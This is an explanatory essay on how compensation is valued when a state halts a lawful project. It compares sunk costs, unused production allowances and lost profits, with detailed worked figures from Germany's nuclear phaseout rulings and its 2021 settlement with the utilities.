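# Valuing compensation for halted projects: sunk costs, unused production rights and lost future profits

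## Three ways to put a figure on a halted project

States sometimes stop projects that were lawful when their owners began them. A government might close nuclear plants early, withdraw a mining concession or cancel a planned wind farm. The owner then seeks compensation, and the dispute soon moves from whether the state must pay to how much. Lawyers work out the amount using constitutional property law, investment treaties between states and ordinary business valuation, and most of the worked cases come from energy and mining. The same question would arise for a very different kind of project if a government mandated a pause in artificial intelligence, ordering developers to stop some or all training or deployment of their most capable models for a time.

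The owner can ask for three different sums. It can ask the state to repay what it spent. If a law or licence allowed it to produce a set quantity, it can ask to be paid for the part it never got to produce. Or it can ask for today's value of the profits it expected.

These figures can differ widely for the same project. The Karaha Bodas Company had a contract to develop geothermal power in Indonesia, but the contract failed after the 1997 Asian currency crisis. According to the arbitration lawyer Pryles in *Lost Profit and Capital Investment*, the company claimed $96 million for its spending and $512.5 million for lost profits, more than five times as much.

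### What the owner spent

Sunk costs are what the owner has already spent on a project and cannot recover by selling the assets. The cost of digging a mine shaft is sunk, while the cost of a truck is sunk only to the extent that the truck has lost resale value.

The advantage of awarding sunk costs is that invoices can prove them. *The Role of Customary International Law in International Investment Law Remedies* (2024) classes this measure as backward-looking, since it rests on amounts the investor paid and needs no forecast. The drawback is that investors expect a profit, and this measure only returns what they spent. Interest can compensate for the delay, but it does not replace the profit.

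Costs are also a poor guide to whether the project was any good. An owner who spent 300 on a mine that would have brought in only 200 gets more by claiming costs than by claiming lost profits, while the owner of a cheap mine on a rich deposit gets far less. The measures therefore have no fixed order from smallest to largest, although owners of promising projects will usually prefer to claim profits.

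German constitutional law uses a narrower category, the frustrated investment, which covers spending that an owner made in justified reliance on a law and that became worthless when the law changed. It excludes money spent before the owner had any right to rely on the law.

### What the owner was allowed to produce

The second measure works only for projects with a legal ceiling on total output, which most projects lack. The main example is the residual electricity volume, the amount of power that German law still allowed a nuclear plant to produce before it had to close.

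In 2002 the German parliament gave each nuclear plant a residual electricity volume, the amount it could still generate, but no fixed closing date. In late 2010 it added enough volume for twelve more years of operation on average. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, it cancelled the additions and fixed a closing date for every plant. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of that law but required a remedy for some of the losses. The court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) found that the 2018 law meant to provide that remedy had never entered into force. In March 2021 the government and the utilities settled for about €2.428 billion in all, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*.

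When the statute caps production, the lost quantity is the allowance minus what the owner produced or could still produce before the closing date. Calculating it does not require a forecast of electricity demand after that date. RWE (2021), one of the utilities, put its lost quantity at 25.9 terawatt-hours, all from the allowance of its Mülheim-Kärlich plant.

The price per unit is harder to set than the quantity. If the state pays the full selling price, the owner receives money that it would have had to spend on fuel and staff. If the state pays only the margin on each unit, the compensation resembles a claim for lost profits, except that the quantity comes from the statute instead of a forecast. The owner also cannot claim profits on output above the statutory ceiling, because the law would never have let it produce that much.

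### What the owner expected to earn

Lost profits are the net earnings that a project would have brought its owner had the state not stopped it. Most of them lie in the future, and money due later is worth less than money in hand, so valuers reduce each year's sum before adding them up. The formula is

PV = CF / (1 + r)^t

where PV is the present value, CF the cash flow, r the yearly discount rate and t the number of years until the cash arrives. Barnes (2025), in *The Discounted Cash Flow Method of Valuing Damages in Arbitration*, gives the simplest case. A certain payment of $800 in one year, at a rate of 4 per cent, is worth

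800 / 1.04 = $769.23

today, because someone who deposits $769.23 at 4 per cent will have $800 when the year is over. For a project with many years of income, the valuer does this for each year and adds the results. That is the whole of the discounted cash flow method, usually shortened to DCF. The trouble lies in the inputs.

Valuers account for risk in the discount rate. Barnes, an economist at a litigation consultancy, imagines an investment that will pay $111 with a probability of 88 per cent and $11 otherwise, or $99 on average. If a safe deposit earns 10 per cent, a certain $99 would be worth $90 today, but most people would rather have the certain $99 than the gamble, so the gamble sells for less than $90. Valuers arrive at that lower price by discounting the average payoff at the safe rate plus a risk premium.

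In standard theory, investors earn a premium only for risk that moves with the wider economy, so a risk specific to one project, such as a permit that may never be granted, should lower the forecast cash flows and leave the discount rate unchanged. Barnes warns about experts who raise a rate from 12 to 15 per cent based on experience and judgment.

Small changes in the discount rate have a large effect over long periods. A payment of €100 million due in ten years is worth about €61 million today at 5 per cent and about €25 million at 15 per cent. Two experts who agree on every forecast can therefore still differ by a factor of two and a half on the present value of the tenth year's profits.

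### The world without the measure, and the date of the valuation

A claim for lost profits compares what happened with a but-for scenario, the course events would have taken without the state's measure. The Permanent Court of International Justice gave the classic statement of this principle in 1928, in a dispute between Germany and Poland over a factory at Chorzów. It held that reparation must, as far as possible, restore the situation that would in all probability have existed without the illegal act.

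This comparison takes account of regulation that already applied. When the German parliament fixed closing dates in 2011, the plants already had a limited life, because the 2002 law required them to shut once they had used up their production volumes. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore measured the 2011 law against that limited life. A utility that compared its position with unlimited operation would have been claiming for a loss that the earlier law had caused.

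A tribunal can base compensation on what the project would have sold for, rather than on the owner's lost profits. Fair market value is the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both were informed and neither was under pressure. It can be estimated by discounted cash flow (DCF), since a buyer pays for future cash, or from comparable transactions, which are sales of similar assets. Both methods exclude the owner's private optimism, because a buyer would not have paid for it.

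Any such value is calculated as of a particular day, the valuation date. *The Role of Customary International Law in International Investment Law Remedies* explains that this date depends on whether the state acted lawfully. International law permits a state to expropriate foreign property if the taking serves a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and is compensated. If the state meets those conditions, the valuation date falls just before the taking, and the valuer uses only what a buyer could have known then. If the taking was unlawful, the tribunal may instead value the asset as of the date of its award, using information that has emerged since the taking. For example, if a state unlawfully takes a mining concession and the deposit later turns out to be larger than anyone thought, the investor can claim for the larger deposit. If the asset has lost value since the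 taking, the investor can keep the earlier date, so the state bears the risk of a fall in value.

### Why the owner cannot have its costs and its full profits

Compensation can cover both sunk costs and lost profits, but the profits must be calculated after deducting those costs, or the costs are counted twice. Suppose the owner spent 100 on a project that would then have brought in cash worth 160 today, after running costs. Of that 160, 100 would have replaced the original outlay and 60 would have been gain. A payment of 160, whether calculated as the lost cash or as 100 for costs plus 60 for profit, puts the owner where it would have been had the project continued. Paying 100 for costs plus the full 160 would leave it 100 better off than that.

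Lawyers call this double recovery, and the rule against it exists because the receipts would have had to repay the costs. An owner may claim both costs and profits only if it first deducts the costs from the profits. The tribunal in *Himpurna*, another Indonesian geothermal case, reasoned the same way and likened claiming both in full to having one's cake and eating it.

The Karaha Bodas award is the standard example of double recovery. The tribunal granted $111.1 million for expenses and a further $150 million for lost profits. Pryles points out that the contract obliged the company to hand over all project assets when it expired, so after thirty years the company would have had only its profits. The award also returned its capital, which it could invest in another business to earn a second return. His criticism holds only if the tribunal had not already deducted the expenses from the $150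 million. There is some doubt about this because the tribunal cut the profit claim heavily, but it also wrote that the company should have the benefit of its bargain "in addition to recovering the expenditures it has incurred", which suggests that it made no such deduction.

The rule has some less obvious consequences:

- Land may still be worth something when the factory on it has reached the end of its life. A forecast of the factory's profits leaves that value out, so Pryles would let the owner claim it on top, less the cost of demolition and cleaning up.
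- The same capital cannot earn interest and profits at once. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts statements of international law, accordingly rejects interest on capital for any period in which the owner also receives the profits from it.
- An owner who receives compensation for unused output cannot also claim the investments it made to produce that output. The German court ruled this out for the 2002 volumes.
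- Money that the owner has not yet spent is not a loss at all. The halt saves it, so the valuer subtracts it from the expected receipts.

### Who sets the sum

A constitutional court reviewing a statute asks whether parliament treated property fairly, and it might never set an amount. The German court let parliament choose the remedy. Parliament could have let some plants run longer, made it practical for the utilities to sell their unused production rights, or paid compensation. If it paid, it owed "adequate" compensation, the German constitutional standard for some burdens on property, which may be less than full value.

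A treaty tribunal, by contrast, hears a foreign investor's claim that a state broke an investment treaty and, if the investor wins, sets the amount of compensation itself. Bonnitcha, Alvarez-Zárate and colleagues (2025), in *The Assessment and Calculation of Damages in Treaty-based ISDS*, note that most older treaties specify compensation only for lawful expropriation. For other breaches, tribunals have normally applied the Chorzów principle of full reparation, which includes lost profits. The International Law Commission's text allows lost profits only "insofar as" the claimant has established them, and tribunals still differ over when a forecast is good enough.

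In a negotiation, neither standard binds anyone directly. Each side compares the offer with what it might get from a judge, and considers the time and money it would take to get a ruling. The German nuclear dispute involved all three settings, because the Swedish utility Vattenfall had also started a treaty arbitration against Germany. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the companies gave up all their cases, including the arbitration, as part of the 2021 deal. S&P Global quoted Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, as telling the market that the deal was a conservative reading of the court rulings but acceptable because it ended years of expensive disputes. A settlement figure is thus fairly weak evidence of what the law requires, because it also reflects what the parties would accept to end the dispute.

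### The example project

Few real disputes involve applying every measure to the same accounts, so an invented project is useful for comparing the measures. Its owner has a licence and a half-built plant that has not yet produced anything. The state stops the project today, at the start of year 1.

| Item | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Spent so far | €400m |
| Part of that sum spent after parliament passed a law to encourage the project | €120m |
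| Resale value of the equipment | €100m |
| Still to spend, at the end of year 1 | €200m |
| Expected net cash, at the end of each of years 2 to 11 | €150m a year |
| Total output the licence allows | 10 million units |

The yearly €150 million is net of running costs but not of construction costs, which it would have had to cover. The accounts don't include a discount rate or a price per unit of output, the two numbers an owner and a state would probably dispute most.

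## Sorting protected losses and counting wasted investment in German law

E.ON, RWE, Vattenfall and the company that operated Vattenfall's Krümmel plant challenged the 2011 closing dates before the Federal Constitutional Court. As the lawyers Wilhelm and Grittmann pointed out after the ruling, energy suppliers could not claim a specific amount in that court. The judgment of 6 December 2016 therefore contains no valuation. The judges decided which losses the state had to compensate and which the owners had to bear, and left parliament to work out the amounts.

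### Why the shutdown was not an expropriation

Under Article 14 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, the state must compensate owners it expropriates, but it normally owes nothing when parliament only sets the "content and limits" of property, which means regulating what owners may do with it. The companies argued that parliament had expropriated part of each plant by cutting the quantity of electricity the plant was allowed to produce.

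The Federal Constitutional Court disagreed. An expropriation requires the owner to lose a specific property right and the state or a third party to acquire it. The utilities still owned their plants after 2011, and nobody else received the right to generate the lost electricity. The court treats a restriction on use as a limit on property, not an expropriation, even if it leaves the property almost worthless to its owner.

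The judges conceded that their case law had not been uniform on whether an expropriation requires someone to acquire the property. They gave two main reasons for requiring it. First, German law now treats many things as property, including shares, copyrights and a tenant's possession of a flat, and parliament needs room to regulate them all. Second, when the state takes something it does not want for itself, the thing is usually a problem, such as the proceeds of a crime or a dangerous breed of dog. If each such case were an expropriation, the state would have to compensate people for property it considered too harmful to leave with them.

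This classification affects both whether owners are compensated and how much they receive. In its draft law to carry out the judgment, *Entwurf eines Sechzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2018), the environment ministry (BMU) noted that compensation for expropriation starts from the full equivalent of what the owner lost. An owner whose property has only been restricted must first show that the burden is disproportionate, and may then receive less than full value.

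When parliament removes a specific property position and nobody acquires it, the court still applies a stricter test of proportionality, and parliament must always consider whether it owes the owner a settlement. Parliament should look first for exemptions or transitional periods and treat payment as the exception. The owner must challenge a disproportionate law itself and cannot accept it and then claim compensation.

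The court also took a narrow view of what the companies owned. A licence to run a reactor is not generally property. The electricity volumes were not property in their own right either, since a company could transfer them only to other German reactors and they were worthless without a reactor. The court protected them as part of the permitted use of the plants. It did not protect mere prospects of revenue and profit, which leaves little room in this setting for a claim based on forecasts of future earnings.

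### Four kinds of loss

The judges gave the strongest protection to the production volumes granted in 2002. Until then, the plants could operate without a time limit. When parliament ended this, it gave the owners enough output to recover their investments and make an adequate profit, assuming a plant would run for 32 years. The volumes were therefore compensation for an earlier restriction, and parliament had meant the companies to plan around them. A new political assessment of nuclear risk was not enough to justify taking them back. RWE's volume for Mülheim-Kärlich had an even firmer basis, because RWE had received it in return for dropping a damages suit and a licence application.

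The court estimated that Vattenfall would be unable to produce about 46,000 gigawatt-hours of its 2002 volumes in its own plants before they closed, and RWE about 36,000 to 42,000. E.ON and the fourth utility, EnBW, would have spare capacity. As the only potential buyers, they could largely dictate the price of any volume that Vattenfall or RWE tried to sell. The judges found no good reason for this unequal treatment. They also rejected the argument that Vattenfall was responsible for its shortfall because Krümmel had stood idle before 2011. The plant had no closing date at the time, so its owner had no need to hurry. Parliament now had to make the 2002 volumes usable or pay for them at a price per megawatt-hour, which the next section covers.

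The 2010 volumes came to more than 1,804 terawatt-hours, over twenty times the combined shortfall of Vattenfall and RWE, and would have kept each plant running for about twelve more years on average. Parliament could cancel them without paying compensation. The companies had given nothing in return for them, and parliament had not granted them to make up for any other loss. The government had introduced them because it wanted nuclear power as a "bridging technology". Parliament also reversed the policy within a few months, before the companies could have reorganised their business around the extra volumes.

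The companies reasonably objected that parliament had judged the risk acceptable in late 2010, and that the accident in Japan had revealed nothing new about German reactors. The court accepted that there might be no new finding about dangers, but held that parliament may still change its mind about a high-risk technology, because tolerating such a risk is a political choice that depends on public acceptance. It added that if owners have made investments that deserve protection, a wish to follow public opinion will often not be enough to justify a sudden change of policy.

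That caution matters for the third kind of loss, money the companies had spent because of the extension. The court required compensation for this loss because Parliament had encouraged the companies to invest, and they did not have to expect it to reverse its decision within the same legislative period. E.ON and RWE described investments at the Isar 1 and Unterweser plants, and argued that without the extension Biblis A would have closed by mid-2011 with no further retrofitting.

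The state can withdraw twelve years of production without compensation but must pay for a retrofit, because the two cases differ in what the owner gave up. When parliament cancelled the 2010 volumes, it put the companies back where they had been a few months earlier, except for those that had meanwhile spent their own money in reliance on the law. Compensation for the volumes would have turned every political favour into a permanent liability of the state, whereas refusing to compensate the investments would have taught companies to delay investing under a new law until it had lasted through an election or two.

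The fourth kind is the cost of adapting to the closing dates, which the companies had to bear themselves. The court named unused fuel elements, penalties for cancelling contracts, and longer work after shutdown because several plants would need storage containers at once. Owners must in principle accept such costs when parliament reorganises a field of law for good reasons. Some of these costs would have arisen later anyway, and the companies had not shown that the burden was intolerable. A commercial valuer would normally count unused stock and cancellation penalties as sunk costs, so a German claim for wasted investment can be considerably smaller than the loss in the owner's books.

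### What "adequate" compensation means

For losses that required a payment, the court asked only for adequate compensation, meaning enough to make the burden on the owner reasonable. The judgment contains no formula or percentage.

When the BMU drafted the rules in 2018, it interpreted the standard differently for the two kinds of loss. For unused volumes, it proposed starting from the value of the electricity and taking account of the risks that the owners no longer ran, such as technical failures, further investment and difficulty in selling the power. For wasted investments, it used the negative interest, which puts the owner where it would have been if it had never relied on the law. The ministry ruled out lost profit and the positive interest, which would put the owner where it would have been if the law had stayed in force. For example, a company that had spent €50 million on a retrofit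 that would have brought in €80 million could claim the €50 million.

Paying less than full value is harder to justify for wasted investments than for unused electricity volumes. An owner who no longer has to produce electricity also avoids the risks of producing it, and avoiding those risks has some value. Money already spent carries no comparable risk to subtract. The draft contained no general percentage cut for wasted investments, only specific deductions.

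The ban on double recovery narrows the claim further, because payment for the unused 2002 volumes already covers the investments behind them. Only the spending on the 2010 volumes, for which nobody received compensation, could count as a frustrated investment.

### Counting a frustrated investment

The valuer begins by fixing the period in which the owner was entitled to rely on the law. The Federal Constitutional Court opened this reliance window on 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted for the extension, and closed it 139 days later, on 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium on the extension. The companies' claims over the three-month shutdown that followed are separate. *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the court's press release on the judgment, gives 8 December 2010 as the date of the vote, which would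 shorten the window by six weeks, but both the judgment and the later legislation use the October date.

Some of the companies wanted protection to start earlier, either with the coalition agreement of October 2009, in which the governing parties said they intended to extend the plants' lives, or with the bill those parties introduced in September 2010. The judges rejected both dates. They reasoned that a bill may weaken an owner's trust in the existing law but cannot create protected trust in a law parliament has not yet passed, so investors act at their own risk until the vote. After the vote, lawyers' disputes over whether the extension was constitutional did not matter, since such disputes are common and only the court can settle them.

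Even with fixed dates, someone has to decide when an investment took place. Under the BMU's draft, an investment took place when the owner committed its money, regardless of when the work was done. A company that signed a contract in September 2010 for work the contractor did in January 2011 therefore had no claim.

The owner then has to show that the law caused the spending. The draft covered structural, technical and organisational measures intended to produce the 2010 volumes, and only to the extent necessary to produce them. It excluded financial investments and anything the owner would have done, or would have had to do, without the extension. The ministry meant to judge this objectively, on the facts and law at the time of the investment decision. For example, if RWE would have closed Biblis A in mid-2011 without the extension, a retrofit to keep it running past that date is good evidence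 of reliance. A repair that the plant needed to operate safely until mid-2011 would fail the test, even if RWE paid for it in the same month as the retrofit.

The investment must also have become worthless because parliament withdrew the 2010 volumes. The draft did not rule out compensation if the fixed closing dates had contributed to the loss as well.

The valuer then subtracts whatever the owner saved or recovered, or could have recovered with reasonable care. The draft dealt with four main items:

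- tax advantages, for example from writing off the investment against taxable profits
- equipment that the company could have used elsewhere, such as in another of its reactors
- costs that it could have avoided by cancelling an order or ending a contract in time
- compensation that the company, or certain related companies, had already received for the same investment

The owner bore a heavier burden of proof than the ministry. It had to prove that it had made a qualifying investment, while the ministry could deduct a benefit that the owner had more likely than not received.

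The draft provided for no interest on wasted investments, although several years had passed since the companies spent the money. Parliament took interest into account when it fixed the final sums in 2021.

### What the companies had to prove, and what they received

The 2018 draft gave companies one year to apply, after which their claims would lapse. They would have to submit evidence of contracts, orders, terminations, cancellations, payments and refunds, along with statements about their tax advantages. The ministry would then set the amount in agreement with the economics ministry. It estimated that each application would take the applicant 200 to 300 hours to prepare and its own officials 1,000 to 1,500 hours to check.

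The ministry called E.ON's and RWE's claims unsubstantiated, although the judges had described them as substantiated, and it expected applications for only a few plants, if any. Wettengel (2019), in *Nuclear power plant operators call for 276 million euros in compensation*, cited a report by the newspaper taz that E.ON, RWE and EnBW had applied for €276 million. The ministry confirmed the figure, and the government had already set aside €250 million in the 2020 budget. Experts doubted that the companies had made extensive investments in so few months.

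The short window supports that doubt somewhat, because €276 million is about €2 million a day. But the ministry's own rule was based on when companies committed their money. A utility can sign a contract for years of work in a single day, so a large total is not implausible in itself. Knowing how much of that work the companies could still have cancelled in March 2011 would be more informative.

No court had to answer this. The companies had applied under the 2018 amendment, which the constitutional court found in 2020 had never entered into force, and the government then negotiated the amounts. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill to carry out the settlement, listed a fixed payment for each company:

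| Company | Compensation for frustrated investments |
| --- | --- |
| EnBW | €80m |
| PreussenElektra, E.ON's nuclear subsidiary | €42.5m |
| RWE | €20m |
| Total | €142.5m |

EnBW received more than half of the money, although it had not been a party to the 2016 case. The applications covered six reactors: Biblis A, Grafenrheinfeld, Isar 1, Philippsburg 1, Neckarwestheim 1 and Unterweser. According to the German government, the amounts took into account the information in the applications, interest, and the tax the companies would owe on the payments. In return, the companies withdrew their applications and gave up further claims.

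The companies thus got about 52 per cent of what they had asked for. The government may well have accepted a smaller share of their spending, because the bill does not divide the payments into costs, interest and tax. It also does not list the accepted and rejected items, so the figures are a poor precedent for the counting rules. The payments were small compared with the compensation for unused volumes, which the BMU's summary of the deal put at €2,285 million, sixteen times as much.

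People disagreed about this outcome. The companies thought the protection had been too weak from the start because it left out the 2010 volumes, the adaptation costs and anything they had spent before the vote. The experts in the taz report suspected that the claims were too generous. *Die Schlussrechnung* (2021), a short comment in the economics journal Wirtschaftsdienst, described the €142 million as only the part of the total cost that came from the government changing course and then changing back. The dispute also reached the Bundestag's environment committee, to which BMU (2021) reported on how the bill fitted the court's statement about compensation.

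The complaint about adaptation costs is probably the strongest. A penalty for cancelling a contract can result from the extension and its withdrawal just as directly as a useless retrofit does. The court answered that owners must bear the ordinary costs of a change in the law. This explains why the state does not pay for every inconvenience, but it gives a valuer little help with an item that fits the description of both a wasted investment and an ordinary cost, such as a penalty on a retrofit contract that the company signed in January 2011.

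### The example project

The owner of the example project has spent €400 million and could sell its equipment for €100 million. Its sunk costs are therefore €300 million. The €200 million it has yet to spend is not included.

If only spending in the reliance window counts, the claim starts from the €120 million that the owner spent after parliament passed the law to encourage the project. That is the most it can receive before interest, and the true figure depends on which equipment it can sell:

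- If the owner bought all the saleable equipment before the law, the full €120 million remains.
- If the resale value is spread evenly over all the spending, a quarter of the €120 million comes back and €90 million remains.
- If the owner bought all the saleable equipment after the law, only €20 million remains.

A valuer could not settle this from the accounts in the first section and would need the purchase records. The valuer would also remove invoices under contracts the owner signed before the vote, and any work the owner would have done without the law. If the builder charges €10 million for cancelling the rest of the construction, the owner would probably have to bear that as an adaptation cost.

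The €120 million limit is correct only if the new law was the owner's sole ground for reliance. The owner in the example also has a licence, and might argue that the €280 million it spent earlier deserves protection because the licence permitted the plant. The German judgment does not rule this out, because its dates concerned only the 2010 extension and the court held that the protection of investments depends on the circumstances of each case. The nuclear companies did not need this argument for their older spending, because the 2002 volumes already covered it.

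Delay can change the result as much as some of these deductions do. The German companies made their investments in 2010 and 2011 and reached a settlement in 2021. At 4 per cent a year, compounded for ten years, the figures become:

| Costs that count | On the day of the halt | With ten years' interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All spending, less resale | €300m | €444m |
| Spending in the window, at most | €120m | €178m |
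| Spending in the window, resale spread evenly | €90m | €133m |
| Spending in the window, at least | €20m | €30m |

A subtler mistake is to deduct the owner's tax saving from compensation that will itself be taxed. Suppose the owner wrote off €120 million against profits from its other businesses and saved 30 per cent tax, or €36 million, leaving an after-tax loss of €84 million. If the state pays €84 million and taxes it at 30 per cent, the owner keeps only about €59 million. If the state pays €120 million and taxes it at the same rate, the owner keeps €84 million, which matches its loss. A valuer who deducts the tax saving should therefore also check whether the owner will pay tax on the compensation, as the government did in 2021.

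### Where the measure goes wrong

An owner that expects the state to repay its costs has less reason to keep them down. It can order better equipment than the project needs, buy from a sister company at a high price, or rush to sign contracts when it senses that a halt is coming. The German rules guard against rushed contracts by making the day of the official notice the cutoff, and against the other two by covering investments only "to the necessary extent". Deciding what was necessary takes engineering judgment, though, and the ministry that decided would also have been the one that paid.

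Overheads can be disputed even when every invoice is honest. The draft accepted organisational measures, so the time that a company's own staff spent planning a retrofit could presumably count. But if the company would have paid those staff anyway, the law did not cause the expense. RWE had claims for both wasted investments and unused volumes. It gained on the investment claim by assigning more of its head-office costs to the retrofits. For the unused volumes, the ministry proposed to deduct overheads from the value of the electricity, so RWE gained by assigning less to power generation. An official who checked the claims separately might accept incompatible sets of accounts.

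The window also favours companies that act quickly. A utility that ordered a retrofit in the week after the vote could claim its cost, while a more careful one that spent five months studying the same retrofit could claim at most the cost of the study. Both lost the same twelve years of production. The court's reasoning supports this difference in treatment, since only the first company had risked substantial money, but the difference gives companies a reason to commit early whenever they think a favourable law may not last.

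The last problem is that repaying costs does not reward investors for risk. Suppose a company invests €100 million in each of two projects, knowing that one will probably fail and that a success will bring in €250 million. One project fails. The state then stops the successful one and repays its €100 million. The company has spent €200 million and recovered half of it. Without the state's intervention, it would have made a profit of €50 million. The repayment covers what the company spent on the stopped project, but the company also needed that project's income to cover the loss on the failed one. This matters less for a retrofit of a working reactor, where the technology is familiar, than for mineral exploration or research, where investors expect most attempts to fail and rely on a few successes to cover the losses.

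## Pricing production allowances that can no longer be used

Apart from the €142.5 million for wasted investment, all the money in the German settlement paid for the 2002 production volumes. To value such a volume, the valuer counts the units the owner had left, subtracts those it could still use, multiplies the rest by a price, and then adjusts for interest and tax. In Germany, setting the price caused the most trouble. Parliament first tried to make the owners establish a price by selling their volumes, but the Federal Constitutional Court rejected that scheme in 2020. The following year, the government and the utilities agreed on €33.22 per megawatt-hour, more than twice the loss that the energy economist Irrek (2021) estimated from public accounts in *Zur Höhe der Ausgleichszahlung für nicht mehr verstrombare Strommengen*.

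### How a lawsuit became a production right

RWE's claim concerned a production allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that could not have produced any of the electricity. The reactor ran for only about a year before it shut down in 1988 because of a flawed licensing procedure. RWE gave up a damages suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate in return for the allowance. According to the Bundesregierung's 2021 bill, the 2002 law assigned the allowance to the idle plant on the basis of a court settlement. Demolition began in 2004 and was under way when the final price came up for negotiation.

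RWE could profit from this volume only by transferring it to reactors that still worked. The volume was in effect a damages payment in electricity instead of cash. It kept its value as long as RWE's other reactors had time to use it. The fixed closing dates set in 2011 shortened that time, leaving RWE with a claim for money again.

### Which units count

A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million. The count for Krümmel is the most instructive because two companies owned the plant. In Vattenfall's *Referentenentwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), its comments on the draft settlement law, the company worked it out as follows:

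| Step | GWh |
| --- | --- |
| Krümmel's volume left on 6 August 2011, when the closing dates took effect | 88,245 |
| Vattenfall's half | 44,123 |
| Less what Vattenfall could still use at the Brokdorf reactor | 3,100 |
| Volume that requires compensation | 41,023 |

The other half belonged to E.ON's subsidiary PreussenElektra, which had no claim because it could use that half in its own reactors. The deduction for Brokdorf follows from the 2016 judgment, which considered each corporate group as a whole. Before claiming, an owner had to move volumes to its other reactors, including those in which it held only a minority stake. Vattenfall owned a fifth of Brokdorf, which could run until the end of 2021.

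Nobody had to show that Krümmel itself could have generated the electricity. Irrek observed that Vattenfall's claim seemed to hold whether or not Krümmel and its smaller sister plant Brunsbüttel were technically fit to run. The volumes could still have value if neither plant worked, because they were transferable and, without the closing dates, other reactors would have had years to use them.

In 2021, it was still uncertain whether some allowances would be used. EnBW thought it might need up to 2,000 GWh of Krümmel's volume for its Neckarwestheim 2 reactor. The parties treated this amount as unusable, so Vattenfall received the full price for it, and EnBW agreed to pay the state €13.92 for each megawatt-hour it generated from that volume. This capped the refund at about €28 million, and the parties did not have to forecast EnBW's needs.

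The unusable allowances also became easier to count as the closing dates approached. In 2016 the court had expected RWE to be left with about 36,000 to 42,000 GWh, but the final figure was 25,900 GWh. At the settlement price, that difference is worth roughly €335 million to €535 million. A state that fixes the payment on the day of the shutdown has to forecast how much other plants will generate over the following years, but Germany already knew most of this when it settled.

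### Why the court rejected the duty to sell first

According to the federal parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2020), the 2018 law required owners to make serious efforts to transfer their unused volumes to a private buyer on adequate terms before seeking compensation from the state. If those efforts failed, they could apply in 2023, after the last reactors had closed, and the environment ministry would then set the amount. The government expected to pay up to €1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*.

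Selling a volume to someone who can use it costs taxpayers nothing and produces a price without any valuation. The Federal Constitutional Court did not object to this approach in principle. It accepted that the state may refuse to pay an owner who has turned down a reasonable sale, according to *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the court's press release on its order of 29 September 2020.

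The owners could not know what counted as a reasonable offer. A company that refused an offer the ministry later judged adequate would get nothing, while one that accepted a poor offer was bound by the price. No procedure would settle this before the reactors closed, so the court held that parliament could not expect owners to bear the risk.

The rule would also have lowered the price it was supposed to reveal. Suppose the state would pay €30 per megawatt-hour, and the owner sees a 40 per cent chance that the ministry will later call a refused offer adequate. Refusing is worth 0.6 × €30 = €18 on average. A buyer who understands this can offer €19 and expect the owner to accept.

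The judges' second objection concerned a cap on the quantities. The law limited compensation to half of the remaining volume at Krümmel and two-thirds at Brunsbüttel, matching Vattenfall's shares in the companies that ran them. This could have left Vattenfall with less than its share. If 100 GWh remained at Krümmel, for example, the operating company could claim for Vattenfall's 50. If it then had to divide the payment equally between its two shareholders, Vattenfall would receive money for only 25, and PreussenElektra would receive the rest without being entitled to compensation. The court did not decide whether company law required this division, but objected that the 2018 law did not clearly rule it out.

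The law also had a formal defect. Parliament had made its entry into force depend on approval from the European Commission, or on the Commission's binding statement that no approval was needed, but the Commission's competition department had sent only a non-binding letter. The Federal Constitutional Court could have ruled on that defect alone. Instead, it explained that the same law would fail even if parliament put it properly into force. Parliament therefore could not simply repair the defect, and the companies had a much stronger position in the talks that followed.

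### How the parties arrived at €33.22

The 2021 settlement based the price on what the same electricity was worth to a competitor that could still produce it. PreussenElektra was using its own share of Krümmel's volume in its remaining reactors. The parties took the power revenue that such volumes could earn from 2019 to 2022 and subtracted costs. Vattenfall said the cost figures came from audited annual accounts. The German government's explanatory memorandum describes the result as actual power prices from 2019 onwards, less full costs, with allowance for "further parameters" that it does not list.

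This method directly addresses the court's complaint about unequal treatment. RWE and Vattenfall get the margin that PreussenElektra earns, so neither is worse off because of which reactors it owned. The government also had the accountancy firm Warth & Klein Grant Thornton review the calculation. The firm could follow the method and the arithmetic and judged the result appropriate, but its opinion does not settle whether a competitor's margin was the right measure to use.

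BMU's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag* (2021), the contract that Germany and the companies signed on 25 March 2021, multiplies the price by the agreed volumes:

| Volume | GWh | State pays per MWh | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mülheim-Kärlich (RWE) | 25,900 | €33.22 | €860.4m |
| Brunsbüttel (Vattenfall) | 7,333 | €33.22 | €243.6m |
| Krümmel, without a buyer (Vattenfall) | 28,023 | €33.22 | €930.9m |
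| Krümmel, sold to PreussenElektra (Vattenfall) | 13,000 | €19.30 | €250.9m |
| Total | 74,256 | €30.78 on average | €2,285.8m |

The state thus paid Vattenfall €1,181.8 million for Krümmel. The lower rate applies to 13,000 GWh that PreussenElektra's reactors still had time to generate. PreussenElektra bought this volume for €13.92 per megawatt-hour and the state added €19.30, so Vattenfall again received €33.22 in total. The sale saved the state about €181 million. To prevent double payment, the companies agreed not to transfer any compensated volume again, apart from the transfers named in the contract.

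The sale was probably a bargain for PreussenElektra. If its reactors earned €33.22 per megawatt-hour, the company gained €19.30 on each one it bought, or €251 million in all. The state paid Vattenfall the same amount to make up the difference. The government could answer that it would have had to pay the full €33.22 per megawatt-hour if PreussenElektra had refused to buy.

### Other prices for the same electricity

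In 2019 Vattenfall sold PreussenElektra production volumes from Krümmel at €27.83 per megawatt-hour. The price came from a real sale between two informed companies, which appears to make it better evidence than any calculation, but Vattenfall objected to it on two grounds. It said that the buyer had largely set the price, as the court had feared in 2016, and that under the 2018 law Vattenfall risked losing all compensation if it did not sell.

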